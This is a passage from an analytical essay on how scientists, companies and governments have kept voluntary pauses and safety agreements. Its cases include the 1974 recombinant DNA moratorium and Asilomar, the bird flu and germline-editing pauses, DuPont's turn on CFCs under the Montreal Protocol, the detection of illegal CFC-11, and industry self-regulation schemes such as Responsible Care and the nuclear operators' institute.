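Berg chaired the resulting committee. In its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), the committee asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as the small loops found in bacteria. The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the new molecules spreading. The committee asked only for care in joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, to consider writing guidelines,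 and called for an international meeting early the next year. It admitted that it was judging potential rather than demonstrated risks.

The halt was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. But some scientists stopped work they had already begun. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a memorandum pledging to stop his experiments of the first type. Others resented the request. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, read a misprinted version as a ban on his long-standing research and complained that the statement was pompous.

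The promised meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with about 150 scientists and 16 journalists. On the last morning Sydney Brenner, a British delegate, proposed a vote on whether work should resume with safeguards, and an overwhelming majority voted in favour. Only four or five people then opposed the full set of rules. Two of them, James Watson and Stanley Cohen, had signed the 1974 letter. Cohen would not support a statement without seeing its wording, and Watson wanted the halt to end without such strict categories. Watson later regretted supporting the halt and campaigned against legislation, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (2025).

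The rules matched the strictness of a laboratory to the estimated risk of the experiment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

| Level | Main precautions added |
|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low risk | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets |
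| Moderate risk | Gloves, low air pressure to keep germs in, and bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High risk | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, and rigorously tested bacteria that can't spread |

Scientists were still not to clone DNA from highly dangerous germs, clone genes for toxins, or grow more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products. Most other work could resume in a safer laboratory or with a weakened bacterium. Participants agreed to share the weakened strains freely, so a group that complied would not have to develop its own.

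The NIH adopted these rules for federally supported laboratories the day after the conference ended and issued fuller guidelines in June 1976. It relaxed them in January 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had caused no harm, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

### Companies outside the funding rules

The 1976 guidelines bound only research that the NIH paid for. Other federal agencies soon required their own grantees to comply, but privately funded work was still not covered. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that most industries had decided to follow the guidelines voluntarily. According to the National Library of Medicine's history of the controversy, however, the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled private laboratories to comply. The Congressional Research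 Service's account is probably closer to the truth, because Congress considered at least twelve bills to regulate the research and passed none. Companies also had a reason to follow the guidelines while those bills were pending, since an accident could have led Congress to pass one.

Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, before the halt was over (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). The named inventors, Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed the letter asking others to stop. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety talks. In April 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech to sell products made with the technique.

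Cohen argued that the patent would improve safety because Stanford could require licensed companies to follow the NIH guidelines. Yi finds little evidence that this worked, and the breach Yi describes occurred in a university laboratory rather than a company. In 1977, during the race to clone the insulin gene, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco used a gene carrier that had been approved but not yet certified. The rules required certification, which he had confused with approval. The university investigated after rumours reached it, so detection depended on rumour even though a funder backed the rules.

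### Why the 1974 halt was easy to keep

The field was small enough for most of its leading figures to fit in one hall, and most of them depended on a few public funders and published in the same journals. Anyone who ran a forbidden experiment would have had trouble taking credit for it without revealing the violation. Commercial interest was growing, but there was no product to sell, and only a few Asilomar attendees worked for companies such as Merck and General Electric.

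The request was also narrow. Berg told Discover that he and his colleagues had singled out only three kinds of experiment and saw no harm in much of the rest. Biologists who complied could work on something else for a few months, and a meeting was already planned to decide what came next. In 1939, by contrast, Szilard's group had asked Joliot to delay publishing "until further notice", at a time when he expected publication to bring funding.

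These advantages were all present at once, so the case can't show which mattered most. The funders' role lasted longest, because the NIH could still withhold grants after the sense of emergency had faded. In 2008 Berg doubted that such a conference could happen again, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*.

### Who was missing at Asilomar

Science for the People, a group that included several molecular biologists, argued in an open letter to the conference that biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone. The group asked them to extend the halt until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The planners had briefly considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but did not. David Baltimore, one of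 the organizers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. Yi adds that commercial interests were already shaping the field while the participants debated laboratory safety.

The usual defence of leaving ethical and political questions out of Asilomar is practical. Baltimore thought they could obscure the technical questions, and the participants barely managed to agree on laboratory safety in three and a half days. A second defence is that decades of research have produced no new epidemic. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH during the later controversy, rejected that kind of hindsight in 1991 because nobody at Asilomar could have known how the research would turn out.

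The narrow agenda led to conflict. Cambridge, Massachusetts, held angry hearings on its universities' research, and Friends of the Earth sued. In 1978 the health secretary asked the NIH to add lay members to its advisory committee. Fredrickson feared they would not understand the science, but later supported the change because it calmed the dispute. This suggests that outsiders could have taken part earlier without wrecking the rules. The organizers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 invited ethicists and social scientists as well as biologists.

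The Asilomar conference left out military uses, and this omission was harder to correct later. An agreement about laboratory safety could not have restrained the secret weapons programme that the Soviet Union was building when it sent scientists to the conference. That programme would go on to use genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics.

### The bird flu pause of 2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but rarely passed from one person to another. In a January 2012 letter to *Science* and *Nature*, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make the virus spread more easily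 among mammals, to give governments and the public time to consider the risks.

Sixty days was far too short for governments to write rules, and the pause lasted until January 2013. The researchers then declared it over in countries that had decided on conditions for the work. Scientists in the United States, and those abroad with American funding, still had to wait for the American government's rules.

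This pause had several of the same advantages as the one in 1974. Few laboratories did the work, and most relied on public money. But it covered only new experiments, and both teams published their existing results during it. An American advisory board had first asked them to leave out key details, then changed its mind.

The American government began the second halt in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments expected to make flu and two dangerous coronaviruses more harmful or more transmissible, and asked scientists who already had grants to pause voluntarily. The halt ended in December 2017 with a new review process. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for this kind of dangerous research until officials had written a new policy. A funder can keep a halt in place after researchers want to resume,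 but the halt doesn't bind anyone with another source of money.

### One defector in germline editing

Germline editing changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child's descendants can inherit the change. In December 2015, the organizers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to make babies this way until researchers had settled the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. Their statement included no promises from the laboratories able to do it, and they did not explain who would judge whether society agreed.

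He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, began recruiting couples in March 2017. In November 2018, on the eve of a second summit in Hong Kong, journalists revealed that he had edited embryos to resist HIV and that twin girls had been born. A third child was born later. The public did not learn of the work until about twenty months after recruitment began, even though He had told several foreign scientists about his plans or the pregnancy. Some of them advised him against it, but none raised a public alarm.

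In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for governments to adopt a formal moratorium for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Other scientific bodies preferred to set standards for any future clinical trial. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, which a summit had no power to do.

He Jiankui's defection led to the birth of three children with edited genomes, but it did not start a race. Joliot's publication in 1939 had left other physicists with little to gain from silence, whereas the birth of the first two children, who were twins, gave He no lead that rivals needed to match. It brought him disgrace instead of credit. A single defector does much less damage to an agreement when there is little to gain from going first.

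### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but organisms use only one. Chemists can already make reversed versions of some proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules, so immune systems might fail to recognize it and the natural enemies of ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, unless compelling evidence showed that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders not to support work towards creating one. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the signatories, had been trying to build a mirror cell but stopped after studying the risks.

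The 38 scientists acted unusually early. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so no one had to abandon a finished experiment, and the organism itself had no market. Mirror-image molecules have possible uses as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the scientists wanted research on them to continue.

In 2025, at meetings in Asilomar, Paris and Manchester, the debate turned to where research toward mirror cells should stop. The hardest case was the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that cells use to make proteins. It could make mirror-image drugs much cheaper to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell. Some scientists wanted to stop before building one, while others thought this would sacrifice useful medicine to prevent a distant danger.

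## When has restraint paid the companies that accepted it?

Unlike most of the scientists who halted their own experiments, the makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had a product on the market and were selling about a billion dollars' worth a year. These cheap, non-toxic gases cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, expanded insulating foam and cleaned circuit boards. They also destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. In the late 1980s governments agreed to phase out CFCs, with the support of the largest producer, the American chemical company DuPont.

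*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy, reports that the company owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s. But its CFC sales of about $600 million in 1987 were roughly 2 percent of its revenue, so it could survive without them.

### From resistance to a ban

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break apart there and release chlorine. Chlorine converts ozone to ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Measurements by the British scientist James Lovelock had already suggested that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air.

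DuPont and other producers put $3–5 million into research on the theory, and DuPont urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also said that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

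Customers began giving up CFCs before the government restricted them. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other companies followed, threatening as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but European producers such as Britain's ICI continued to supply CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the ban. The ban also left them with more factories than they needed, and for over a decade CFC prices rose no faster than inflation.

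In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on the remaining uses of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and DuPont helped organize a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to fight them. The pressure soon eased because the Reagan administration had little sympathy for the proposal and the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of future ozone loss. DuPont had identified several substitutes by then, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs, and it stopped funding the search.

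British scientists reported in 1985 that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. By 1986 EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85 percent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up. That June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began modelling what would happen if production kept growing by several percent a year, as the industry expected. Almost every scenario produced significant ozone loss. They concluded that production should stay at its existing level, and senior management agreed. In September DuPont publicly supported an international limit.

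Governments adopted that limit, the Montreal Protocol, on 16 September 1987. It required them to halve CFC production in stages. DuPont supported the treaty but resisted stronger limits. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions." The letter appears in *Du Pont*, a hostile account of the company. On 15 March an international scientific panel that included McFarland reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

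### Why DuPont changed its position

Explanations for the change include new science, the threat of American regulation, fear of foreign competitors and the profits from substitutes. The timing of events helps distinguish between these explanations.

| Date | Scientific evidence | Threat of tighter limits | DuPont's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | National Academy predicts 16% ozone loss | High: EPA proposes wider limits | Organizes opposition |
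| 1982–83 | Academy lowers its estimate to 2–4% | Low | Has stopped funding substitutes |
| 1986 | Ozone hole known, but its cause disputed | High: EPA calls for 85% cut | Supports a global limit |
| Early March 1988 | Strong evidence that chlorine causes the hole | Treaty requires 50% cut | Opposes dramatic cuts |
| Late March 1988 | Ozone loss measured over the north | Deeper cuts expected | Announces end of production |

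DuPont said that it had followed the science. That explanation fits the company's reversal in March 1988, which came within days of a scientific report, but fits its actions in 1986 less well. Scientists were then still arguing over whether industrial chlorine or a natural process caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the Academy's latest estimates of ozone loss were far below the 16 percent that had failed to persuade DuPont in 1980. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gave science a central place in his memoir *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), but he wrote that the delegates worked from models of gradual global loss and did not discuss the hole, which mainly influenced public opinion.

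DuPont's changes follow the threat of American regulation more closely. When the threat receded in the early 1980s, the company dropped its research on substitutes. The threat then returned, partly because the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the EPA and won a settlement that committed the agency to a decision on domestic production, as an NRDC campaigner recalls in the group's *Clean Air Warrior*. Steed and the Alliance's director believed that strict rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. But DuPont had also faced the threat of regulation in 1980 and fought it, so something else must explain why it cooperated the second time.

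The aerosol ban is probably part of the answer. DuPont had seen what happened when American companies stopped and European ones did not, and another purely American rule could have repeated the experience. A treaty would bind its competitors too. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support depended on assurances that the terms would not favor European producers. DuPont made its 1988 decision unilaterally, but by then the treaty had already committed its main rivals' governments to large cuts. Its head of external affairs also argued that if the company waited, another producer would announce a phase-out first and take the credit.

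Maxwell and Briscoe emphasize profit most. CFC-11 and CFC-12, the main products, had earned little since the late 1970s. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Making them required chemical engineering and investments of hundreds of millions of dollars that only a few large companies could manage. No customer would pay those prices while CFCs were available, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. Years later a DuPont manager, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, said of the industry that "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle."

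Profit also does not easily explain the timing, because the same opportunity had existed in principle since the late 1970s. Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont's progress on substitutes as limited, although European producers suspected a secret breakthrough. DuPont asked for a transition of 20 to 30 years when the EPA wanted ten, and a company with a finished replacement would have had more reason to hurry. Most plausibly, regulation made some limit likely, the treaty removed the foreign advantage, and the prospect of selling substitutes made cooperation more attractive than another fight. The new evidence of 1988 then shortened the schedule.

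DuPont had supported regulation partly to create a market for substitutes, but they earned less than it had hoped. Electronics companies, which bought the most profitable of its remaining CFCs, switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. DuPont also could not control later regulation. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that still damage ozone, though less. DuPont had planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs.

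### How the Montreal Protocol kept rivals in

The first negotiations, in the early 1980s, went badly. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed banning CFC aerosols, which they had mostly done already. The European Community, whose factories had plenty of spare capacity, proposed capping production capacity. As Benedick observed, each side was offering a treaty that would burden only the other. The great powers had reasoned similarly about balloons in 1899.

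The treaty that they eventually signed had these terms:

| Part | Montreal Protocol as adopted in 1987 |
|---|---|
| Parties | 24 governments and the European Community signed on the first day; every country has since joined |
| What it limited | Production and consumption of five CFCs and three halons, gases used in fire extinguishers |
| Staged cuts | CFCs frozen at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut by 20 percent from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998 |
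| Checking | Governments report their own figures each year; no inspections |
| Outsiders | Members stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and later products that contain them |
| Poorer countries | Ten extra years for those that used little |
| Taking effect | Needed at least 11 ratifications, from states with two-thirds of 1986 consumption |
| Leaving | One year's notice, after the first four years of limits |

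The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, a definition that settled a commercial dispute. Western Europe exported much of its output, while American factories sold nearly all of theirs at home. A limit on production alone would have left American companies with no surplus to sell to Europe's foreign customers, so the negotiators limited consumption as well.

The Montreal Protocol would bind nobody until countries accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it. This protected the first governments to ratify from restricting their own companies and then waiting years for competitors to follow. The American delegation had wanted a threshold of 90 percent, which would have given more protection but allowed a few large holdouts to block the treaty. The ban on torpedo boats had failed in 1899 because its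 supporters insisted on unanimity. Enough governments ratified for the Protocol to take effect on 1 January 1989.

The trade ban addressed the risk that outsiders would sell to the customers that members had abandoned or attract the members' factories. It closed members' markets to outsiders, so staying out became more expensive as the membership grew. Suppose that joining costs a country 10 and staying out costs it 0.5 in lost trade for every member. With 10 members, staying out costs 5, so it is cheaper than joining. With 30 members, it costs 15, so joining is cheaper. Protection of the ozone layer hardly affects the choice, because a small country gets nearly the same protection whether it joins or not. The ban thus turned something like a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, and the threshold helped to assemble the first members.

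The economist Scott Barrett has made the best-known version of this argument. In *Environment and Statecraft*, he argues that a treaty has to restructure incentives so that countries benefit from cooperating, and that most treaties fail to do this. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, he presents the Protocol's tightening limits and trade ban as lessons for climate negotiators. But a threat to stop trading only works if other countries believe it, and they may doubt it because carrying it out also hurts the country that made it. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett warns that strong trade restrictions in a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy. The threat was easier to believe for CFCs because they were a small part of world trade, and a member that stopped importing them also protected its own producers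 from foreign competitors that faced no limits.

The trade ban wasn't enough to bring in the largest poorer countries. They used few CFCs but expected to use many more, and they pointed out that industrialized countries accounted for over 80 percent of consumption and had caused the problem. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created the Multilateral Fund to pay poorer countries' costs of switching. The fund began with $160 million for three years, plus up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Governments in London also banned exports to non-members from 1993, so the timing doesn't reveal how much of the later growth in membership was due to the payments rather than the trade rules. DuPont and the other large producers avoided compulsory licensing of their new technology, though the richer countries promised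 to make the technology easier to obtain.

Governments still bargain hard over money. Before a November 2026 meeting in Kigali, an expert panel estimated that the poorer countries would need $1.23–1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, reported that governments agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

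Economists disagree about how much the Protocol itself changed. Some argue from the CFC data that a voluntary treaty can only write down what each country would have done anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) compared the emissions to be expected with and without cooperation and reached the opposite conclusion. The sceptics' argument is stronger for the United States. The EPA estimated that the Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths. Even if no other country had taken part, the same cuts would have brought it more than $1.3 trillion. On those estimates, the US government was not in a prisoner's dilemma, because the cuts were worth making whatever other countries did. DuPont was in a different position, since it would have borne part of the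 cost of acting alone and received almost none of that benefit.

### The secret return of CFC-11

The most serious known violation involved CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam. Even poorer countries had to end production by 2010, and governments were reporting almost none. CFC-11 takes decades to break down in the air, so scientists could predict how quickly its concentration should fall. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported in *Nature* that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but leaks could not easily explain such a large change. The team calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

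The same measurements suggested where the emissions were coming from. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a northern source. At an observatory in Hawaii, air with extra CFC-11 also contained other industrial gases typical of eastern Asia. Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma were close enough to detect separate plumes. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used weather models to work out where that air had come from, and in 2019 they reported that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Much of the world had no station close enough to locate the rest.

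Eighteen Chinese foam companies admitted to investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China had accepted $150 million from the Multilateral Fund to close its CFC factories, but foam makers with thin margins still had a reason to buy from illegal ones. Restricting CFCs had promised DuPont a new market, but it only raised costs for these foam makers.

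The Chinese government inspected foam factories and shut down illegal producers, and in 2020 a court sentenced the head of a foam company to ten months in prison. The other members of the treaty asked for information but imposed no penalty. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their level before the increase.

The illegal production of CFC-11 took more than five years to detect, but the delay did limited harm. Ozone loss builds up slowly, so a few years of illegal production delayed recovery only slightly, and some Chinese foam makers' use of CFC-11 gave no other country a reason to start making it. The same delay would be disastrous in a contest with a decisive prize.

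The next violation could be harder to find because the monitoring network is shrinking, as Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports. At Kigali, governments discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how host countries would run them. They also considered a gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas the treaty now controls. They settled on further study and encouraged members to share data voluntarily.

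### Is the ozone layer recovering?

Governments have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. In the 2022 edition of a four-yearly assessment sponsored by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, the latest published in full, scientists projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if policies stay in place, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

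The hole's size in any one year is weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, because unusually strong winds around the South Pole kept a wide area cold enough for ozone to break down. NOAA (2026) reported that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still as common as in 2000, and that long-term recovery was on track.

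A legal exemption may now be a bigger problem than cheating. The Montreal Protocol doesn't limit ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions from these uses are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Together with space debris, they could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

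### When a firm gains from a limit on its own product

A limit can raise a firm's profits if the firm has a substitute that customers will buy only once the limit exists. A substitute sold at five times the original's price matches the original's revenue even if volume falls by 80 percent. DuPont hoped HCFCs would keep 40 percent of the volume, which at that price would double revenue. From that revenue, the firm has to recover higher production costs and its investment in new factories.

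Customers also have to accept the higher price. Most accepted it easily because CFCs were a small part of the cost of the products that contained them. If the refrigerant makes up 1 percent of the price of a refrigerator, making it five times as expensive adds only 4 percent to the total. The firm needs an advantage over its rivals in the new market as well, or competition will drive the price back down. DuPont had research skills that small producers lacked, and Maxwell and Briscoe identify those producers, especially in poorer countries, as the main losers. The large companies also planned to specialize in different substitutes, which would have limited competition among them, so the phase-out could have some of the effects of a cartel while also protecting the ozone layer.

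Even a firm with nothing new to sell may accept a limit if it expects a worse one otherwise. DuPont thought a treaty would be milder than American regulation and would also bind its competitors, which American regulation would not. This motive is common, and probably applies to more industries than profit from substitutes does. American chemical companies, for instance, supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts trade with countries that have not joined.

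Several of DuPont's other advantages were unusual. CFCs brought in little of its revenue, the main CFCs had been barely profitable for years, and fewer than six large producers dominated the industry. Its chemists had found possible substitutes before it needed them, and the costs of switching were spread thinly across many users. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that conditions would be as favourable for climate policy, because its costs would be concentrated and its benefits spread widely.

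The same approach worked again with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. About twenty years after it changed its position on CFCs, DuPont also backed a phase-out of HFCs, and in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to include a schedule for reducing them. Both times, the limit applied to an older chemical that newer ones could replace in most uses. Neither case shows how a company would respond to a limit on its newest and most valuable product.

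## Do industries keep the safety promises their members make to one another?

DuPont expected to sell the replacements for CFCs at a higher price, but most safety promises bring no such reward. A chemical company that prevents leaks, or a DNA supplier that checks its customers, pays for the extra work and sells the same product. Companies have made such promises to one another anyway, usually after a disaster or a scandal. The results have varied with who could check on the companies and what a violator stood to lose.

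| Promise | Who checked | What a violator could lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators' institute, 1979 | Visiting inspectors | Standing among peers, cheap insurance and, through the regulator, permission to operate | Much safer plants, for several reasons |
| Responsible Care (chemicals), 1989 | Each company assessed itself until the 2000s | Membership, in principle | Members cut pollution no faster than non-members |
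| DNA order screening, 2009 | An industry consortium, when a company joined | Membership, in principle | Most of the world's capacity covered; legal rules now arriving |
| Facial recognition halts, 2020 | Nobody | Reputation | Police bought from other companies |
| Pledge not to arm robots, 2022 | Nobody | Reputation | Armies and others armed robots anyway |

### Hostages of one another

In December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked poisonous gas and killed thousands of people. The disaster also hurt the reputations of chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

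When companies share a reputation, each can free ride, benefiting from the others' safety efforts without contributing. Suppose a disaster at any of an industry's 20 companies costs each of them $50 million in lost business and new regulation, and one company can spend $2 million to cut its own chance of a disaster by one percentage point. On average, that saves the industry $10 million but the company only $0.5 million. Unless a disaster would also do great damage to its own property, the company does better by keeping the money, though it would still benefit if its competitors spent theirs.

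A company with half of the industry's business, however, would bear half of the $1 billion loss, so the same $2 million would save it $5 million. This fits King and Lenox's finding that larger and better-known companies were more likely to join the chemical industry's scheme.

An industry's reputation also differs from a shared resource such as a fishery, because a trade association can improve the reputation without making its members any safer. Nash finds, in a chapter on trade associations' environmental codes, that such codes have appeared only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. Distrust gives companies a reason to adopt a code, but they may not need to follow it to improve their reputation.

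### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989, following a Canadian programme. The association's roughly 180 members accounted for most of the American industry's output, and each had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered how companies should organize their work and set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply with a minor reduction, such as using less office paper.

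Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association said it would expel persistent violators but had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Enforcement was weak partly because competition law often restricts the penalties that rivals may impose on one another.

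King and Lenox tested the programme using data on the toxic emissions that factories must report to the EPA. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 members in the data when it began and 160 at the end of the period. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

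The members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that test is weak because it depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members began improving faster while members continued at their old pace, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards companies outside it.

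Companies choose whether to join, so members might have polluted more for reasons unrelated to the programme. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) accounts for this by using regulatory pressure on each company's other plants. If regulators force a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the company as a whole, but its plant in Louisiana faces no new pressure. Changes at the Louisiana plant are therefore better evidence of the effect of membership. Across 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline.

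The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. In an earlier draft that covered fewer plants, the same economists found no average effect on pollution relative to plant size in most of their tests, and an increase of 7 to 9 percent in several. Their method also assumes that a company doesn't apply what it learns at one plant to its others. But neither version, nor the study by King and Lenox, found that members on average cut pollution faster than non-members.

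*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), however, found that membership made accidents less likely. A plausible reason is that an explosion wrecks the owner's plant and gets into the news, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. The programme may have helped companies do what they already had their own reasons to do.

The association told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that it had replaced the codes and added a security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that the association made independent certification mandatory for every member in 2005. The poor results on pollution therefore apply to the programme without outside checks, and don't establish how well the later version works.

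### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the owners of America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The chief executive of Detroit Edison told his counterparts that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". The title of the main study of the institute, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), echoes that remark.

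INPO's inspections were much more demanding than the chemical makers' self-assessments. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) describes INPO's inspections around 2010, when the industry had 104 reactors at 66 sites. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, watched the staff work on site for two more, and then took another week or two to write and review its report.

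INPO then gave the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them every plant's grade by name. Executives whose plants got a 4 had to explain themselves on the spot. One chief executive whom Rees interviewed called this "management by embarrassment". The meetings let executives act on their interest in one another's safety, because they could see which company was endangering the rest, press it to improve, and lend it experts. The chemical makers largely lacked such a mechanism.

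The companies faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They insured their plants through a jointly owned mutual insurer, which charged less for plants with good grades. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere. None had ever tried, and the insurer's board would probably have considered cancelling the cover of any company that did.

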